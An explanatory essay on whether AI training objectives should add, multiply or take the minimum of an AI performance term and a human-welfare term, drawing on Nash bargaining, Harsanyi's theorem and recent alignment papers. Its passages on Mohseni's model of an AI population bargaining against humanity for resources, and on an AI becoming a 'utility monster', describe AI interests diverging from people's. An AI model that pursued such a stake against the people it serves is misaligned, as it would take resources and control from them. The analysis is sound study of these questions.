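# Multiplying an AI's performance by human welfare: what product objectives imply for AI systems that serve people

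## What it means to multiply an AI's score by human welfare

A product objective scores an AI system by multiplying a number for its performance by a number for the welfare of the people it serves. Developers shape AI systems largely by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. If the score counts only task success, training can produce an assistant that completes tasks in ways that harm its users. If it counts only user welfare, the developer has to trust that everything else worth having will follow. Multiplying the two is one way to keep both in the score, because the product is zero if either number is zero.

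The mathematics is much older than this use of it. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how two people who can gain by cooperating should divide the gain. He chose the arrangement that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from where that person would stand without a deal. Economists now call this the Nash bargaining solution and call the no-deal outcome the disagreement point. They also use the product for whole populations. Nash social welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, or their geometric mean, which ranks outcomes the same way.

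Nash illustrates this with a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigns each good a value for each of them. The product is largest when Bill hands over everything but the box and Jack everything but the hat. Bill then gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so letting Bill keep it would raise the total gain from 17 to 18. But it would lower the product to 56, so under Nash's rule Jack gets the ball.

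Researchers have only recently begun to train AI on multiplied scores. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on a reward equal to the square root of the product of two scores, one for the user and one for the model.

### The human term and the AI term

The human term, H, is the objective's measure of human welfare, and it can differ from how well people are actually doing. In GTAlign, half of H is the quality of the answer, a fifth is whether its length falls in a range that suits readers, and three tenths is a penalty on long reasoning that keeps the user waiting. Those are sensible things to measure, but a reply could score well on all of them and still leave a person worse off.

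If the system serves many people, H has to combine their utilities into one number before it is multiplied by A. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists the usual ways to do this: the average, the geometric mean, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for spread. The two-term product A × H gives the AI term as much weight as all the people together, since doubling A makes up for halving everyone's welfare. If the AI were instead one party among a million and one in Nash social welfare, it would get about a millionth of the weight.

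A is the AI term, the number that stands for the AI's side. People have meant three quite different things by it.

Often A is just a score for how well the system did its task. Zhu and colleagues call their A "LLM welfare", but its components are answer quality (weighted 0.4), length (0.2), adherence to a required format (0.2) and the quality of a payoff matrix (0.2). The payoff matrix is a small table in which the model estimates how each kind of reply would serve the user and itself. None of these components measures how the model fares. Answer quality also makes up a large share of both A and H, so the two will often rise and fall together. The forum post *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* discusses a similar pair, an alignment score and a performance score. It compares trading one off against the other with securing a set amount of alignment before pursuing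 performance.

A can also stand for the benefit to the operator, the company that runs the system. GTAlign touches on this in discussing pricing. Under a flat subscription, each extra word costs the operator money but adds nothing to the user's bill. When users pay by the word, longer replies cost them more and earn the operator more. The same long reply can therefore lower A under a subscription and raise it under per-word pricing.

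On the third reading, A measures the AI's own goals or welfare. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humanity and the AI population as two parties who divide resources. The agreement they reach maximises

(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p

where u is each side's payoff, d is what each gets if bargaining fails, and p is the AI's bargaining power. Mohseni makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems: a party's preferences summarise what its members reliably do. Putting AI's *welfare* into A is a bolder step, because it presupposes that things can go well or badly for the AI itself. Mohseni also notes that if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the second party is whoever controls it, which brings back the operator.

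The arguments for and against multiplying depend on what A stands for. If A is task performance, the case for the product has to rest on the kind of system it produces, because a task score is not a party that can be owed a fair share. Bargaining theory fits better if A stands for the operator, which does have interests, though one may ask why a company's profit should weigh as much as its users' welfare. If A is the AI's own goals, it also matters what the product is used for. Mohseni uses it to predict what two parties would agree on, while Zhu and colleagues use it as a training target. It could work well for one purpose and poorly for the other.

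### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

An additive objective, also called utilitarian or linear, scores an outcome by A + H, usually with a weight on each term. A product objective scores it by A × H, or more generally by A^a × H^b, where the exponents act as weights. A maximin objective scores it by the smaller of A and H.

Suppose a developer must choose among three versions of an assistant, X, Y and Z, and has a score for each on performance and human welfare.

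| Option | A | H | A + H | A × H | Smaller of A and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| Z | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

A developer who adds the two scores will pick X, one who multiplies them will pick Y, and one who maximizes the lower of the two will pick Z. Moving from X to Y lowers A by four points and raises H by only three, so the sum falls. But the product rises, because A falls by 40 percent while H quadruples. Moving from Y to Z lowers A by a quarter and raises H by only an eighth, so the product falls, though the lower score still rises.

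Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give an even smaller case, in which two AI agents must coordinate on payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2). The sum is higher for (4, 1), the minimum is higher for (2, 2), and the products tie at 4. If the agents toss a fair coin between the two, their expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5. The product of these is 4.5, which is higher than for either sure outcome. Stastny and colleagues regard all three choices as reasonable, and they warn that agents from different developers, each built around a respectable rule, can fail to cooperate because the rules disagree. Researchers do not always argue for the rule they use. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, measures how socially desirable an outcome is by the sum of the agents' rewards, a common default in the field.

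### What a utility number leaves open

All of this arithmetic assumes that each score measures a definite amount. For human welfare, that is a large assumption, for reasons explained in standard utility theory.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. This assignment is called a utility function. One can build it by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. The number for any outcome in between is the chance of getting the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the person would find exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. If that chance is 70 percent, the outcome gets 0.7.

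The 0 and the 1 in this procedure were arbitrary choices. Starting from 32 and 212 would describe the person's preferences equally well, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Nash notes that if u is a utility function for someone, so is au + b for any positive a. The person's preferences therefore don't determine the scale's unit or zero, or how to convert it to anyone else's scale.

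When scores are added, the choice of option depends on the unit used for H. Doubling every H, as if the welfare survey ran to 20 instead of 10, changes the three options' sums to 12, 14 and 13.5, so Y wins. Multiplying every H by 10 changes the sums to 20, 46 and 49.5, so Z wins. The minimum is just as sensitive to the unit, but its choice moves in the other direction, from Z to Y at a factor of 2 and to X at a factor of 10. The products all double or grow tenfold together, so Y still has the highest product in both cases.

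This property is called scale invariance, which means that the chosen outcome stays the same when one term is multiplied by a fixed positive number. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows the same contrast in games. The price of anarchy compares the welfare that self-interested players reach with the best they could reach jointly. Changing one player's units changes the result if welfare is measured as a sum, but not if it is measured as Nash welfare. The same problem arises in Mohseni's model, where the AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff, and the weight α is its degree of alignment. Mohseni warns that a value such as α = 0.9 means something only relative to a choice of units.

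Unlike the unit, the zero point, the level of a term that counts as nothing, can affect how a product ranks options but not how a sum does. Adding a constant to every H raises every sum by the same amount, so the order stays the same. It raises each product by that constant times A, which differs from option to option, so moving the zero can change which option wins. A product therefore needs a justified zero. Nash used the disagreement point as zero and left the unit free, but an AI assistant has no such obvious zero.

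How much this matters again depends on how we read A. If A is a task score rather than a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, its designer chose the unit, perhaps with care, and can choose weights to match. Scale invariance is then useful as protection against a carelessly chosen unit, but it is not a matter of principle.

### One dial for the three rules

The sum, the product and the minimum look like three unrelated ideas. They are in fact three settings of one formula, which economists call the CES family, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights it reads

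W = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) controls how easily a surplus in one term makes up for a shortage in the other. At ρ = 1, the formula is the plain average of A and H, so it ranks options the same way their sum does. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, √(AH), which ranks options the same way the product does. As ρ goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches the smaller of A and H.

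The middle case is the least obvious, because setting ρ = 0 in the formula means dividing by zero. We can instead take the formula's logarithm and let ρ approach 0. For small ρ, A^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln A and H^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln H, so the bracket is close to 1 + ρ(½ ln A + ½ ln H). The bracket's logarithm is then close to ρ(½ ln A + ½ ln H). Dividing by ρ gives ½ ln A + ½ ln H, which is the logarithm of √(AH).

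Of the three options, X scores highest under addition and stays highest until ρ falls to about 0.77. Y then leads until ρ reaches about −4.7, a range that includes the product at ρ = 0, and Z leads below that. Choosing Y therefore doesn't commit anyone to multiplying, because Y scores highest here under a fairly wide range of compromises between efficiency and equality.

Other scores besides the product also have the zero veto, meaning that the whole score is zero whenever either term is zero. Zhu and colleagues require this veto, equal treatment of the two terms, and a score that rises when either term rises. They show that the veto rules out every ρ above 0, and they choose the product, but every finite ρ below 0 also meets their three conditions. Only ρ = 0 is scale invariant, so changing the unit of H multiplies every option's score by the same number. At any other ρ, changing the unit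 has the same effect as changing H's weight.

*Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026), which uses p for ρ, restates a classical theorem that gives a reason to stay within this family. A welfare function belongs to the family, possibly with unequal weights, if it is continuous, rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, and doubles when everyone's utility doubles. If it must also favour transfers from the better-off to the worse-off, the exponent has to be below 1, which excludes the plain sum. But the theorem needs at least three parties. With only two terms, the condition about unaffected people has no force, and other blends, such as A + H + √(AH), also satisfy the conditions. For A and H, the family is a convenient way to lay out the options, but it doesn't include all of them.

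### What one more point of human welfare is worth

The rules differ most plainly in how much a small improvement in H increases the reward. This is the marginal value of the human term, and it determines how strongly training pushes the AI towards improving human welfare.

Under the sum, one more point of H always adds one point to the score, or its fixed weight if the sum is weighted. Under the product, it adds A points, which is 10 at X, 6 at Y and 4.5 at Z. Under the minimum, it adds one point while H is lower than A and nothing once H reaches A, so it adds one point at X and Y and nothing at Z.

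The product thus gives the most weight to human welfare when the AI term is largest, which seems desirable for a very capable system. But the amount that helping people adds to the score shrinks as A falls, and at A = 0 it is nothing. The formula is symmetric, so one more point of A adds H to the score. The two terms trade off in percentages, so raising H by a quarter exactly makes up for cutting A by a fifth, whatever their starting values.

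GTAlign's square root changes the size of these values without changing the order of the options. The marginal value of H becomes ½√(A/H), which shrinks as H grows, whereas in the plain product it is A, however high H is. Zhu and colleagues count this shrinking among the advantages of their reward because it directs training towards whichever side is doing worse. *The Geometric Expectation* recommends thinking of Nash bargaining in terms of geometric means instead of raw products. Both rank the options identically when outcomes are certain, but their rankings can differ when a system has to average over outcomes it cannot predict.

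### Four positions

One position is to multiply the AI's performance by human welfare, so that neither term can be ignored and nobody has to say how many points of one equal a point of the other. Another is to add them, counting gains and losses at a fixed rate and being honest about what that rate is. A third is to give priority to whichever term is lower, because a high score on one does not excuse a poor score on the other. The last is to make human welfare the whole objective, so that task performance matters only as far as it serves people. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a version of this last view, in which a machine has human preferences as its objective, is uncertain what they are, and therefore "will defer to human control actions".

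Among X, Y and Z, someone who looked only at H would choose Z, as the maximin rule does, but the two agree only because of the options in this example. Suppose a fourth option scores 2 on A and 8 on H. It has the highest H, but its sum of 10, product of 16 and minimum of 2 are all lower than the best among X, Y and Z, so each of the four positions now leads to a different choice.

Which position is better depends partly on how each rule handles gambles, where a product can behave oddly, and partly on whether models that learn from a product make better assistants than models that learn from a sum. The zero point is also a problem, because anyone who can move it can change the answer. H is only a measurement, so it also matters whether an AI system could raise it without making people better off.

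## The case for multiplying

A developer who wants an assistant to be both capable and good for its users has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Adding the two scores requires an exchange rate, such as how many points on a coding benchmark are worth one point on a survey of users' well-being, and developers rarely have evidence for choosing one. People who favour multiplying argue that it gives a sensible answer without an exchange rate, and that under fairly mild conditions it is the only rule that does.

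They also like the zero veto, as Zhu and colleagues did, but other rules, such as the minimum, have it too. The argument for choosing the product over those rules comes from Nash.

### Nash's axioms

Nash did not start from the product. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and then showed that only one rule meets them. Modern accounts, such as *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024), list four. For an AI term A and a human term H, both measured from the disagreement point, they are:

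1. Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both sides.
2. Symmetry: if the set of feasible outcomes looks the same when the two sides swap places, both sides get the same amount.
3. Scale invariance: measuring one side's utility in different units does not change which outcome the rule picks.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice.

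Nash lists only three of these as assumptions about the bargain. Scale invariance follows from how he defines utilities: they have no fixed unit, so a rule that depended on the unit would depend on an arbitrary choice. He interprets symmetry as equal bargaining skill. He defends independence by arguing that if two people would choose a certain bargain from all those available, they should be willing to agree in advance not to consider some of the others.

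Symmetry is the hardest of the four conditions to justify when A is a task score, because the idea of bargaining skill doesn't apply to a benchmark. Without symmetry, the other three conditions and a requirement that both sides gain something still lead to a product, A^a × H^b, but they don't determine the exponents. Mohseni's formula, with its bargaining power p, has this form.

### The proof

Suppose the feasible set is bounded, includes its boundary, and contains at least one outcome from which both sides gain. Suppose also that it is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. Then some outcome in the set maximizes the product A × H. Scale invariance lets us choose units for A and H that put this outcome at (1, 1).

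No feasible outcome can then have A + H greater than 2. To see why, imagine one at (1 + s, 1 + t), with s + t above zero. Mix a small fraction ε of it with (1, 1). The mixture has the product

(1 + εs)(1 + εt) = 1 + ε(s + t) + ε²st

and for small enough ε the middle term outweighs the last one, so the product is above 1. But 1 was supposed to be the highest product available. The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line A + H = 2.

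Next, we draw a large square below that line, with (1, 1) at the middle of the side that lies on the line. The square is big enough to contain the whole feasible set. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal amounts for both parties, and Pareto optimality would require a point on the line. Only (1, 1) satisfies both requirements. If we then remove the points that weren't originally feasible, (1, 1) remains, so by independence it is still the choice. Changing back to the old units gives the outcome with the highest product.

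Convexity guarantees that the small mixture exists and that only one pair of payoffs maximizes the product. For example, the payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2) both have a product of 4, but a fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), with a product of 4.5.

People who bargain can usually toss a coin to choose between two deals, but a developer choosing among finished models may have only a few separate options. Suppose a fourth assistant, W (A = 11, H = 2), joins X (10, 1), Y (6, 4) and Z (4.5, 4.5). Y still has the highest product, 24 to W's 22. But in units that put Y at (1, 1), W is at about (1.83, 0.5), which is above the line in Nash's proof where the two scores add up to 2. Giving W to 40 percent of users and Y to the rest would average 8 on A and 3.2 on H, for a product of 25.6. If the developer can't or won't split users this way, Nash's proof no longer applies to the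 choice.

The same difficulty comes up in training. *FedHV* (2026) describes a method for training one network on several objectives at once by maximizing a form of Nash welfare. It does not call the result a Nash bargain, because the set of outcomes a neural network can reach is generally nonconvex. It claims only a local result, that when training has nearly converged, no small change can raise the score by much. Scale invariance still holds, because it holds for products over any set of options, but the developer can no longer rely on Nash's proof that no other rule meets his conditions.

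### Weights and exponents

Scale invariance matters most when someone changes the units without meaning to change anything else. If the welfare survey switches from a 10-point to a 100-point scale, a developer who multiplies the scores will still ship Y, but one who adds them or takes the minimum will ship a different assistant.

A developer who thinks the product A × H undervalues users might double the human term. But A × 2H equals 2 × (A × H), so every option's score doubles and the ranking stays the same. Only an exponent can give H more weight. Under A × H², a small percentage rise in H makes up for a percentage fall in A about twice as large.

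With A × H^b, the developer picks X if b is below about 0.37, Y if b is between 0.37 and about 2.44, and Z if b is higher. The scores for X, Y and Z are 10, 96 and 91 at b = 2, and 10, 384 and 410 at b = 3. Changing the units of A or H doesn't change the thresholds, because they depend only on the ratios between the options' A values and between their H values.

The exponent is still a value judgment, so multiplying doesn't make the developer neutral. The developer now has to decide how many percent of performance to trade for a percent of welfare, rather than how many points to trade for a point. One for one is an obvious default for percentages, but there is no such default for points until somebody fixes the units.

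Multiplying also removes only one exchange rate, the one between A and H. A and H are often sums, and their weights still have to be chosen. In GTAlign, the weights on answer quality and length inside H affect the outcome. The scale of the product also matters if training adds a separate penalty to the reward, such as one for drifting too far from the original model. Doubling the product then weakens the penalty relative to the product, without changing the balance between A and H.

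### Dividing a resource

The rules differ especially sharply when the AI is far more productive than people. Suppose a society has one unit of some resource, such as electricity, and gives a share x to people and the rest to an AI system. Each side turns its share into its score at a constant rate, so A = k(1 − x) and H = sx.

The sum is k + (s − k)x. If k is larger than s, this is highest at x = 0, so the AI gets everything. The product is ks × x(1 − x), which is highest at x = ½ whatever k and s are. The minimum is highest when the two scores are equal, at x = k/(k + s).

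| AI's productivity relative to people's (k/s) | People's share under the sum | Under the product | Under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | Half | 9% |
| 1 | Any split ties | Half | Half |
| 10 | None | Half | 91% |
| 1,000 | None | Half | 99.9% |

This is a large part of the product's appeal to its supporters. AI systems may become enormously productive, and a rule that gives them everything as soon as they edge ahead is frightening. The minimum protects people's share but can sacrifice a remarkable amount of A. With k = 1,000 and s = 1, it gives up about 499 points of A, compared with the product, to raise H from 0.5 to just under 1.

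The half-and-half result depends on constant returns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning, points out that Nash's rule gives a risk-averse bargainer a smaller share. In its example, the bargain maximizes x√(1 − x), so the side with square-root utility gets a third. Human welfare probably has diminishing returns too. If H = s√x while A stays linear, people get a third of the resource, and if H is proportional to x^0.1, they get about 9 percent.

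This is less bad for the product than it looks, because people who are satisfied so quickly don't need much. With the exponent of 0.1, 9 percent of the resource gives them 79 percent of the welfare they would have if they got all of it. Their share still doesn't depend on k, whereas under the sum with H = s√x, they get a quarter of the resource when k equals s but only a four-hundredth when k is ten times s.

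The equal split is harder to defend if A is only a benchmark score, because then nobody is owed the other half.

### A scale on which the rivals agree

Another way to arrive at the product may appeal to people who are drawn both to adding the terms and to protecting the lower one. Those two rules disagree about X, Y and Z in the original units. But if we divide every A by 6 and every H by 4, Y moves to (1, 1). The sums become 1.92 for X, 2 for Y and 1.88 for Z, and the minimums become 0.25, 1 and 0.75, so both rules now choose Y.

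This works for any convex set of options, for a reason given in Nash's proof. If the scores are rescaled so that the outcome with the highest product is at (1, 1), no feasible outcome has a sum above 2, so (1, 1) has the highest sum. It also has the highest minimum, because an outcome with both scores above 1 would have a sum above 2.

The idea goes back to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), he calls an outcome acceptable only if some scaling of the players' utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he describes these scaling factors as hypothetical exchange rates, which one can always find and which are often unique. Aumann, another game theorist, treats Nash's solution as an instance of Shapley's more general method. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution* (2023),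 Rachmilevitch credits Shapley with proving that Nash's solution is the only one that is both equitable and efficient on some scale and doesn't depend on the original units of utility.

Only Y can have both equal scores and the highest total, even though the scale is picked to fit the answer. Rescaling the options to put X at (1, 1) moves Y to (0.6, 4), which has a much higher total. If Z is at (1, 1) instead, X has a higher total than Z. The solution still implies the exchange rate, so this test doesn't show that six points of performance are really worth four of welfare.

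The argument extends to any number of parties, each with a weight, if the weights add up to 1. The Nash point is then the outcome with the highest weighted average of ln u, where u is each party's utility. Utilities can be rescaled so that everyone has a utility of 1 there. If another outcome had a higher weighted average utility, 1 + ε, shifting a tiny probability towards it would raise the average utility at rate ε. Since ln u has a slope of 1 at u = 1, the average of ln u would rise at the same rate, which is impossible because it is already at its maximum. So the Nash point also has the highest weighted average utility on this scale. Nobody can rise above 1 unless somebody else falls below it, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

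With three or more parties, however, the Nash point may not be the only outcome that passes. Suppose Carol can get at most 1 whatever happens to the others, and Alice's and Bob's utilities a and b can be anything with a² + b² ≤ 1. The Nash point gives Alice and Bob about 0.71 each. But multiplying Alice's utility by 6 and Bob's by 8, and leaving Carol's alone, gives the outcome (0.6, 0.8, 1) the highest possible sum, 11. It also has the highest possible minimum, because Carol is the worst off at 1 and can't go higher. To rule out cases like this, which don't arise with two parties, one has to require that everyone end up equal on the new scale, not just that the lowest score be as high as possible.

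The number of parties also affects whether the product is a compromise. Rachmilevitch shows that when two parties divide something with diminishing returns, the Nash share lies between the share that maximizes the sum and the share that equalizes utilities. With three parties, it can fall outside that range. Suppose three people turn a resource into utility at rates of 10, 5 and 1. Nash's rule gives each of them a third, so the second person gets a utility of 1.67. Maximizing the sum would give that person nothing, and equalizing utilities would give them 0.77. So it is fair to call A × H a compromise, but a product taken over many users isn't always one.

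### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Adding an AI's performance to human welfare is vulnerable to this problem because a large enough number in one term can outweigh anything in the other. An AI system would be a utility monster if its measured benefit per unit of electricity were a million times a person's, even if the only reason was the scale its developer chose.

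Maximizing the minimum is vulnerable to the opposite kind of monster, a person who is almost impossible to please. Suppose the best imaginable life raises this person's score from zero to a billionth of a point, while everyone else can easily reach 10. Maximizing the minimum would mean devoting nearly all resources to that billionth. In a two-term objective, a badly designed welfare survey whose answers hardly change could similarly lead a developer to sacrifice performance for changes that nobody notices.

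Under the product, multiplying one party's scores by a million or dividing them by a billion doesn't let any party dominate, because only percentage changes matter. A party whose score is close to zero can still have great influence, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a doubling. The product's protection against domination therefore depends on how well the zero point is chosen.

### From one bargain to a full ranking

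Nash's theorem picks one outcome from a set, but training needs a reward that scores every answer, including the bad ones. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura supplied a suitable theory in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They measure each person's utility from a common origin, one of the worst states imaginable for everyone. They require a ranking that places one outcome above another when everyone prefers it, treats everyone alike, varies continuously, and compares two outcomes using only people's preferences over those outcomes and the origin. The only ranking that meets these conditions orders outcomes by the product of everyone's gains over the origin.

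For two terms, plotting ln A against ln H shows why a ranking that doesn't depend on units leads to a product. Changing the unit of A shifts every point sideways by the same distance, and changing the unit of H shifts every point up or down by the same distance. If units don't matter, two equally good points stay equally good after any such shift. So if going right by p and down by q leaves us just as well off, doing it twice does too. Going half as far must too, because if the first half-step were an improvement, the second would be as well, and so would the whole step. The curves connecting equally good outcomes must therefore be parallel straight lines. That means the score is a ln A + b ln H, which ranks outcomes the same way as A^a × H^b.

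This argument assumes only that the ranking is continuous, rises with both terms and doesn't depend on their units. It doesn't require a third party or convexity, and is arguably better than Nash's argument for a developer who wants to score answers one by one. If the ranking must also stay the same when A and H swap places, their exponents must be equal, which gives the same ranking as the plain product.

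### Nash welfare across several users

An early use of Nash welfare in AI research was to settle disagreements among users. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asks people to compare pairs of answers, fits a model that predicts which answers they prefer, and trains the AI on that model's scores. RLHF usually fits one model to everybody's comparisons, but in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) estimate a separate reward for each group. They then choose a single policy, or way of answering, that has the highest Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian welfare. The paper was among the first theoretical treatments of RLHF with several parties, though Bakker and colleagues had already used the wider CES family of welfare functions in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards statements that people with different views could accept.

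In one example, two equally large groups score three answers. One group scores them 1, ½ and 0, and the other scores them 0, ½ and 1. If the developer pools all the comparisons, the answers look equally good, and the developer may end up by chance with one that gives half the population nothing. Adding the two groups' scores also produces a tie, at 1 for each answer. Multiplying them gives 0, ¼ and 0, so the middle answer has the highest Nash welfare.

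To allow for error in its estimates, the method finds a range of plausible rewards for each group and judges every policy by the least favourable rewards in that range. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen policy's welfare can fall short of the best, and this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per group. The groups' values also share some underlying structure, so data from one group helps to estimate the rewards of another.

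But comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, so Zhong and colleagues have to add a constant to make every value positive. They warn that a different constant may lead to a different policy. With a very large constant, the product would rank most policies in the same order as the sum. Their guarantee also assumes that people report their preferences honestly, and they cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that people can sometimes gain by misreporting under methods like this one.

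*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) has since applied a welfare objective at an earlier stage, to decide how to divide a budget for human feedback among different kinds of people. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), concludes that such objectives make it harder for one group to dominate, but that their behaviour depends strongly on which welfare function the developer chooses. None of this is direct evidence for A × H, because Zhong and colleagues multiply people's values by one another and include no term for the AI.

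### The objection to independence

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most doubt of Nash's four conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with monotonicity and proved that the new set of four axioms also leads to exactly one solution. Monotonicity means that if new possibilities raise the best that one side can get at every level the other might demand, that side should not end up with less.

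The product violates this condition because maximizing it can lower human welfare even when better assistants become possible. Suppose the best available assistants, plotted by performance (A) and human welfare (H), lie along two straight lines, from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5) and from there to (10, 0). The highest product is at (7.5, 7.5). A better training method then moves the frontier out to the line from (0, 10) to (10, 7). Users could now be better off at every positive level of performance, but the highest product is at (10, 7), so human welfare falls from 7.5 to 7. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could possibly get, which on the new frontier is about (7.7, 7.7).

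A supporter of the product can answer that a 7 percent loss in H is acceptable in exchange for a 33 percent gain in A. That answer is consistent, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks users should share in every improvement. Maximizing the sum leads to the same change here, from (7.5, 7.5) to (10, 7).

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has awkward cases too. If the feasible outcomes are all those with A + H up to 10, both rules give (5, 5). If it then turns out that no assistant can score above 5 on H, (5, 5) is still available, and maximizing the product still gives it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives about (6.7, 3.3), because the highest possible H has halved. Users lose a third of their welfare because of the removal of options that neither rule would have selected.

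Independence is also practical to accept in training. Any fixed reward that scores each outcome by its own A and H satisfies it, because removing a losing option can't change which option scores highest. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule depends on the best attainable A and the best attainable H, which a developer often learns only after a good deal of training, if at all.

A bargaining rule can satisfy both monotonicity and independence if it gives up scale invariance. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that the egalitarian rule, which gives both sides equal gains, satisfies the usual requirements except scale invariance. Someone who trusts a common unit for performance and welfare doesn't need scale invariance, and so has much less reason to multiply.

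## The case for adding, and how products behave under uncertainty

The best-known argument for adding starts from the fact that we usually choose between chances of outcomes rather than certain outcomes, and it doesn't assume that performance and welfare share a common unit. Uncertainty also complicates multiplying, because "maximize the product" then has several meanings, which can lead to opposite choices.

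### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He asked how to rank prospects on behalf of a group, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises roughly as follows:

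1. Each person's ranking of prospects meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each person has a utility function, and the better prospect for them is the one with the higher average utility.
2. The overall ranking meets the same conditions.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

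Philosophers call the third premise ex ante Pareto, because it compares prospects before anyone knows how they will turn out. The three premises imply that the overall ranking orders prospects by the average of a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, which allows negative weights. The third premise used here is stronger and makes every weight positive.

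Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that rests on comparing two coin flips. Let A and H be the utilities of two parties, and let V(A, H) be the overall value of an outcome, on a scale where V(0, 0) = 0. The first flip gives (A, H) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (A, 0) on heads and (0, H) on tails. In both flips, each party has an even chance of its own score and an even chance of zero. The flips are therefore equally good for each party, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, their average values must then be equal:

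½V(A, H) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(A, 0) + ½V(0, H)

So V(A, H) = V(A, 0) + V(0, H). When H stays at zero, only the first party is affected, so the overall ranking of gambles must match that party's ranking. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in their unit and zero point, so V(A, 0) must be A times some weight. The same argument applies to H, so V = w_A × A + w_H × H.

A product can't satisfy this equation, because if V is A × H, both terms on the right are zero, whatever A and H are. Ruling out the product depends on the claim that the two flips are equally good, even though the parties rise and fall together in the first and one of them always loses in the second.

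That claim is easier to accept if A belongs to a real party, such as the operator, than if A is a task score. A developer who scores tasks may care whether performance and welfare occur in the same reply. Accurate instructions that harm the user and a kind reply that doesn't help may both be worthless, even though each scores well on one term. A developer who thinks so has a reason to reject the third premise.

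### Adding in reward learning

People who work on AI have used the theorem to justify additive objectives. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applied it to an imagined AI that acts for all of humanity and concluded that such an AI should maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites the theorem to justify aiming for the population's average utility when learning one reward function from people who disagree.

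They also acknowledge a gap in this argument. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, while their own describe how people rate definite answers. In the usual model of such ratings, the size of a preference comes from how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may have little to do with the risks they would take to get it.

Standard RLHF doesn't reliably find the average utility anyway. Adapting an example from Aouad and colleagues, suppose 70 percent of users prefer a new answer to the old one by 1 point, and 30 percent prefer the old one by 10 points. The new answer lowers average utility by 2.3 points. But users with the mild preference choose the new answer about 73 percent of the time, and users with the strong preference can at most reject it every time. The new answer therefore wins about 51 percent of all comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward.

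Aouad and colleagues' method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent in simulations with AI personas modelled on real people. But it assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. They aren't in this example, and the method would also choose the new answer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the broader point that a reward model trained on pooled judgments always applies some implicit rule for combining them. A developer can end up with weights that nobody chose.

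### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this criticism. A developer could give welfare the same weight as performance, or a thousand times as much, and satisfy the premises either way, so the theorem doesn't supply the missing exchange rate between A and H.

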